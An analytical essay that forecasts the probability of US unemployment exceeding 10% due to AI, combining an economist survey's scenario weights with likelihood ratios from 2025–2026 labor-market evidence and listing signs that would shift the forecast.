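The survey's scenarios counted an ability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. They left open how quickly firms would use these abilities, so the survey separated forecasts of what AI could do from forecasts of its effects.

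| Economists' answers | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Everything considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the scenario | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Labor force participation in 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Labor force participation in 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

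Apart from the scenario probabilities, these are median forecasts. The other groups' forecasts were mostly similar, and superforecasters gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 12.6%. Although economists thought moderate or rapid progress more likely than not, their overall forecasts stayed close to recent trends. Many explained that firms had taken decades to make full use of electricity and computers. Others expected an aging population, trade wars or shortages of chips and power to offset the gains. Karger and colleagues suspect that some participants stuck too closely to the past because the survey showed historical figures beside each question.

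The forecasts for the rapid scenario depart much further from the trend. Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62% in February 2026. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected it to fall by 7 percentage points by 2050. In the slow scenario it would fall by 2.8 points, mainly because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues attribute the other 4.2 points, or about 10 million people, to AI.

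Most of those people would not count as unemployed, because the official definition covers only people who are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. The median economist expected unemployment of 6% in 2050 even in the rapid scenario. If everyone AI had pushed out of the labor force were still looking for work, the rate would be nearly 13%. AI could therefore eliminate millions of jobs without unemployment passing 10%, so a forecaster who cares about lost jobs should also ask about labor force participation.

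Karger and colleagues don't report a chance of unemployment above 10%, but their figures allow a rough estimate. When they pooled the economists' forecasts for 2030, the standard deviation was 2.5 percentage points overall and 3.0 in the rapid scenario. A distribution of the usual shape for unemployment rates, with a median of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, gives about a 5% chance of unemployment above 10%. In the rapid scenario, where the median is 6%, the chance is about 12%. These estimates are for 2030 alone, and the chance of passing 10% in at least one of five years would be somewhat higher.

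### What the experts disagree about

Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts Amodei's 10–20% with a forecast from the investment bank Goldman Sachs that unemployment would rise by about half a point while workers adjusted. They could disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, argued that the dispute is mainly about capability.

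Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance in the economists' forecasts by source. For unemployment in 2030, 81% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen in a given scenario, and another 15% came from economists disagreeing with each other on that question. Disagreement about which scenario would arrive accounted for only 0.2%. Most of the rest came from individual economists being unsure which scenario to expect.

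Suppose, for example, that two economists both expect 5% unemployment without rapid AI progress and 6% with it. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%, their forecasts are 5.1% and 5.3%. Now suppose they agree on a 15% chance and still expect 5% unemployment without rapid progress, but one expects 5% with it and the other 15%. Their forecasts are 5.0% and 6.5%, a much larger gap.

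The result therefore depends on most economists expecting AI to have little effect on unemployment. Capability matters a lot to someone who expects 20% unemployment after rapid progress and 5% otherwise, because raising the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 30% would raise that person's forecast by three points. Economists may also have pictured different abilities when they read the rapid scenario, so some of their disagreement about effects may really have been about capability. Karger and colleagues think this happened only a little, because participants described similar abilities in their written explanations.

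The finding is consistent with the long argument over extinction, in which skeptics and worried experts expected similar AI capabilities by 2100 but disagreed about the consequences. More accurate capability forecasts would settle only part of the dispute about jobs.

### Combining the scenarios

The scenarios let a forecaster estimate capability and effects separately and then combine them. The weights below are round numbers close to the economists' averages. The chances for the slow and moderate scenarios come from the record since 1948, and the 20% is a judgment. All these numbers are illustrative.

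| Scenario | Weight | Chance of a year above 10% | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 5% | 2.0 points |
| Moderate | 45% | 6% | 2.7 points |
| Rapid | 15% | 20% | 3.0 points |
| Total | 100% | | 7.7% |

The 20% is higher than the 12% that the economists' figures imply for 2030 because it covers five years instead of one and allows for the possibility that economists have relied too heavily on the past. A much higher figure is hard to justify with this deadline. If AI reached the rapid scenario only at the end of 2030, firms would have a single year to replace enough people to push the average for 2031 above 10%. Some people who lost their jobs would also stop looking for work, so they wouldn't count as unemployed, and the government would probably respond.

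Someone who expects firms to act much faster might still say 50%, which would make the total 12.2%. The next table shows how the total changes with that chance and with the weight on the rapid scenario. The other two scenarios split the remaining weight in the same proportion as before.

| Weight on the rapid scenario | 10% chance if rapid | 20% chance if rapid | 50% chance if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
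| 15% | 6.2% | 7.7% | 12.2% |
| 30% | 6.9% | 9.9% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 7.8% | 12.8% | 27.8% |

The chance of high unemployment after rapid progress is the most important input, because reasonable people disagree about it most. Raising it from 12% to 50% adds almost six percentage points to the total, while raising the weight on the rapid scenario from 10% to 30% adds about three. The two are multiplied together, so the more harm a forecaster expects from rapid progress, the more closely they should follow news about AI capabilities.

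The next most important input is how much weight to give the Depression. If it counts in full, the chance in the slow and moderate scenarios is 10% instead of 5% or 6%, and the total rises to 11.5%. Two people who agree about everything to do with AI could therefore still differ by almost four points.

The 15% weight on rapid progress is probably already too low. LEAP asked a shorter version of the same questions in February 2026, and the median economist gave the rapid scenario 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. (The main survey's average was higher than its median because a few economists gave large figures.) Since then, AI has again improved faster than most forecasters expected, especially in mathematics and programming. But the rapid scenario also requires capable robots, and reliability and costs that match a person's. A weight of 30% seems reasonable, and it raises the total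 to 9.9%. The median forecasts for growth and participation were about the same in both surveys, which suggests that economists came to expect more from AI without expecting much more disruption.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Next, the forecaster estimates how probable each piece of evidence on jobs would be if large effects on employment were coming within five years, and how probable it would be if they were not. These probabilities are judgments, and other people will choose different ones.

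Amodei's position has moved since his warning in May 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May 2026 he said that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand to fill a person's time and make them ten times as productive. In June he argued that lasting job losses might be built into the technology.

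Amodei sees new models before the public does, so his warning is some evidence of what they can do. But the head of an AI company who believes in his product might well give the same warning even if the effect on unemployment were going to be small. Hinton made a similar mistake about radiologists. If the chance of such a warning is 60% when large effects are coming and 50% when they are not, the likelihood ratio is 1.2.

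His prediction covers the period from one to five years after May 2025, and about an eighth of that period had passed by the end of November 2026. If unemployment was equally likely to reach 10% at any time in the period, its failure to do so by then should cut the odds on his prediction by only about an eighth.

The strongest evidence that AI has harmed employment comes from a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which Karger and colleagues summarize. After generative AI spread, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it fell by 13% relative to other workers. Older workers were barely affected. Wages in the exposed jobs rose, which fits the idea that firms kept experienced people and hired fewer beginners.

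Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard then found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not linked to whether a worker's firm had adopted AI. If AI were the cause, firms that used it should have cut back more than firms that didn't. Something else, such as weaker demand for the work, could explain the decline in both countries. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale found that the mix of occupations in the United States had stayed broadly stable.

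Taken alone, the decline in young workers' employment might be twice as likely if large effects were coming as if they weren't, say 60% against 30%. The Danish and Yale results should reduce that ratio from 2 to about 1.25. The decline is also much too small to amount to mass unemployment. If young people in the most exposed occupations make up about 2% of the labor force, which is a guess, a 13% fall in their employment would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to the unemployment rate, even if none of them found other work.

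The latest US job figures, for November 2026, look mixed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, while unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The government also lowered its earlier figures for September and October by a total of 78,000 jobs.

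The fall in unemployment makes the job market look stronger than it is. Over the year, the number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000, but the number of people with jobs also fell, by about 120,000. The labor force shrank because participation dropped from 62.5% to 61.8%. If participation had stayed the same, with no extra jobs, the unemployment rate would have been about 5%.

A forecaster shouldn't attribute that drop to AI without better evidence. Participation has hardly changed since January, so most of the decline came around the turn of the year, when the government also updates the population estimates behind the survey. Retirement has been lowering participation for two decades. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. People with university degrees, who do much of the work that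 chatbots are best at, had an unemployment rate of 2.4% in November, down from 2.9% a year earlier.

Comparisons between occupations are more informative because a weak economy affects most of them at once. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, compared workers whose tasks Claude often automates with workers whose tasks it doesn't. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among the exposed group and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. McCrory's employer has a reason to reassure the public, but his finding contradicts its chief executive. Smith (2026) adds in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* that employment among people of prime working age was near a record high in September. Software developers' share of the labor force was also near a record high and rising, although AI now writes much of their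 code.

If large effects were coming within five years, we would have a fair chance of seeing them by now in the occupations most exposed to AI. But unemployment could stay low until AI became reliable enough to work alone. Suppose the chance of seeing a job market this quiet was 60% if large effects were coming and 90% if they weren't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.67.

| Evidence | If large effects are coming | If they are not | Likelihood ratio |
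|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's prediction | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Young workers, with the Danish and Yale results | 50% | 40% | 1.25 |
| The job market in 2026 | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |

The three ratios multiply to very nearly 1, so applying all three would barely change the forecast. But Amodei's prediction and the study of young workers were public when the survey participants gave their answers. A forecaster who starts from the survey has already counted them, at least in part, and should apply only the ratio for the 2026 figures.

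Those figures apply only to the risk from AI. Of the 9.9%, about 5.5 points are the chance that would remain if rapid progress made no difference, and 4.4 points are the extra risk from AI. The ratio of 0.67 cuts the extra risk to about 3 points, for a total of about 8.5%. The total varies proportionally less than the ratio. It would be about 12% with a ratio of 1.5 and about 7% with a ratio of 0.4.

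### What should move the forecast

A forecaster who says 8.5% should also say in advance which signs would change that forecast. The figures below use the same assumptions as the forecast, and each applies to one sign on its own.

| Sign | New forecast |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, AI clearly matches the rapid scenario | 14% |
| Within a year and without a recession, unemployment rises by two points more in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed | 16% |
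| Both of these happen | 31% |
| Unemployment averages more than 6% in 2027 or 2028, whatever the cause | 15% |
| Unemployment averages less than 5% in both 2027 and 2028 | 5% |

The first figure comes from raising the weight on the rapid scenario to 80%. Even a capability breakthrough that large adds only five or six percentage points to the forecast, because the chance of high unemployment after rapid progress is only about 16%. It was 20% before counting the 2026 job figures. A new record on a difficult test should add much less. Every ten points added to the weight on the rapid scenario raise the forecast by about one point.

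The widening gap between occupations is the most useful sign, because AI would produce it and a recession normally would not. The 16% figure is based on an assumed 40% chance that the gap appears within a year if large effects are coming, and a 10% chance if they are not. If the gap doesn't appear, the forecast should fall to about 7.5%. McCrory's comparison already tracks something close to this gap, so forecasters don't need to wait for a new survey.

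The 15% chance that unemployment reaches a yearly average of 10% after rising past 6% is based on the historical record. Since 1948, annual unemployment has climbed above 6% in seven separate spells, and none reached 10%. Laplace's rule therefore gives the next such spell a 1/9, or 11%, chance of doing so. Including the Depression as an eighth spell, one that did reach 10%, raises the chance to 2/10, or 20%. The 15% lies between these two estimates. Most rises past 6% would come from ordinary recessions, so such a rise is a reason to worry about the economy rather than evidence about AI.

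A shock to one group should also move the forecast, but not too far. On Metaculus' *Will unemployed US citizens be provided with average benefits* (2025), a page that lists related forecasts, the crowd gave a 33% chance that unemployment among recent graduates would reach 20% for three months before 2030, but only a 7% chance that private employers would lay off 20 million Americans in one quarter. If the 33% is right, a forecaster who now gives 10% overall unemployment an 8.5% chance could raise that to at most about 26% after such a shock to graduates, even if 10% unemployment could never happen without one. A forecaster who would raise it to 60% should already be above 8.5% today.

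A single bad jobs report is not on the list because revisions can erase much of the surprise within two months. The November figure missed economists' expectations by 96,000 jobs, but the government had just revised September's figure by 57,000. A further fall in labor force participation among people aged 25 to 54, most of whom are too young to have retired, would be more worrying. It would raise the chance that AI is displacing people but barely change the chance of 10% unemployment, because people who stop looking for work are not counted as unemployed.
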